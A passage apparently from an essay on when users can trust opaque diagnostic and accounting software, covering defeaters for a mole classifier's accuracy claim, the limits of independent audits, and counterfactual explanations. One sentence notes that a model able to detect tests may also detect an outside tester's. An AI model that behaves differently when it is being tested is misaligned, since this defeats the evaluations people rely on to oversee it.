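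| The clinic's photographs resemble the test photographs | Same camera, similar patients | Surgeons had drawn on many of the test lesions |
| The clinic has the software that the company tested | A comparison of the two files | An update after the test |

The company investigates the second defeater by scoring lesions with and without ink separately. Sensitivity without ink is only 77.5%, as in the earlier example, so the 85% claim is false for the doctor's clinic. The company can retrain the network or lower its claim to perhaps 70%. The leaflet's 90% figure was accurate, and the company found the problem only because it had to look for reasons the figure might not apply.

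It is hard to know when to stop looking for defeaters in an opaque tool. The mole company can't inspect the learned rule for possible failures, so its list of defeaters contains only those that somebody has thought of or stumbled on. The company can say it knows of no remaining credible doubt, but it has less reason than the thermometer's engineer to think none exists. An outside assessor may think of more defeaters, especially if the company rewards her for finding them.

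### What outside testing can and cannot correct

Outside testing is best at addressing problems caused by the designers' interests. An independent tester has less reason to hide a failure, drop awkward cases or choose a flattering definition of success. In the University of Michigan's study of the Epic Sepsis Model, for example, the researchers chose their own definition of sepsis. If the tester publishes her plan in advance and reports every result, users also don't have to worry about unreported tests.

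Some limits are the same whoever does the testing. An outsider needs as many failure-free trials as the designers to support a claim that the failure rate is low. A model that can detect tests may detect hers too. She may have more time or better tools than the designers had for studying the model's internals, but these won't help her explain its outputs if nobody knows how. Her report also covers only the version she tested, and the company may release another a month later.

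The user of an audited tool still has to trust someone. A doctor who reads the auditor's report hasn't checked the auditor's work, just as she never checked the company's. The audit helps her if the auditor is competent and approving a bad tool would ruin the auditor's reputation. It helps much less if the company chose the auditor for being the least demanding of several candidates.

Outside testing also does little to help a person who faces a particular wrong output. Huang and Grote examine counterfactual explanations, which describe what change to the input would have changed the decision. For example, a bank's model might have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been higher. They conclude that these explanations are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. Telling a subpostmaster that her accounts would have balanced with £2,000 more in the till would not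 help her find the software bug. Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask a model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, which could reveal some faults in how it decides.

In the invented example, an independent audit might have correctly reported that Horizon was right about 99.8% of branches. Prosecutors could have quoted that figure against each of the 20 innocent subpostmasters. To defend herself, each would have needed the error records for her own branch and someone qualified to read them.
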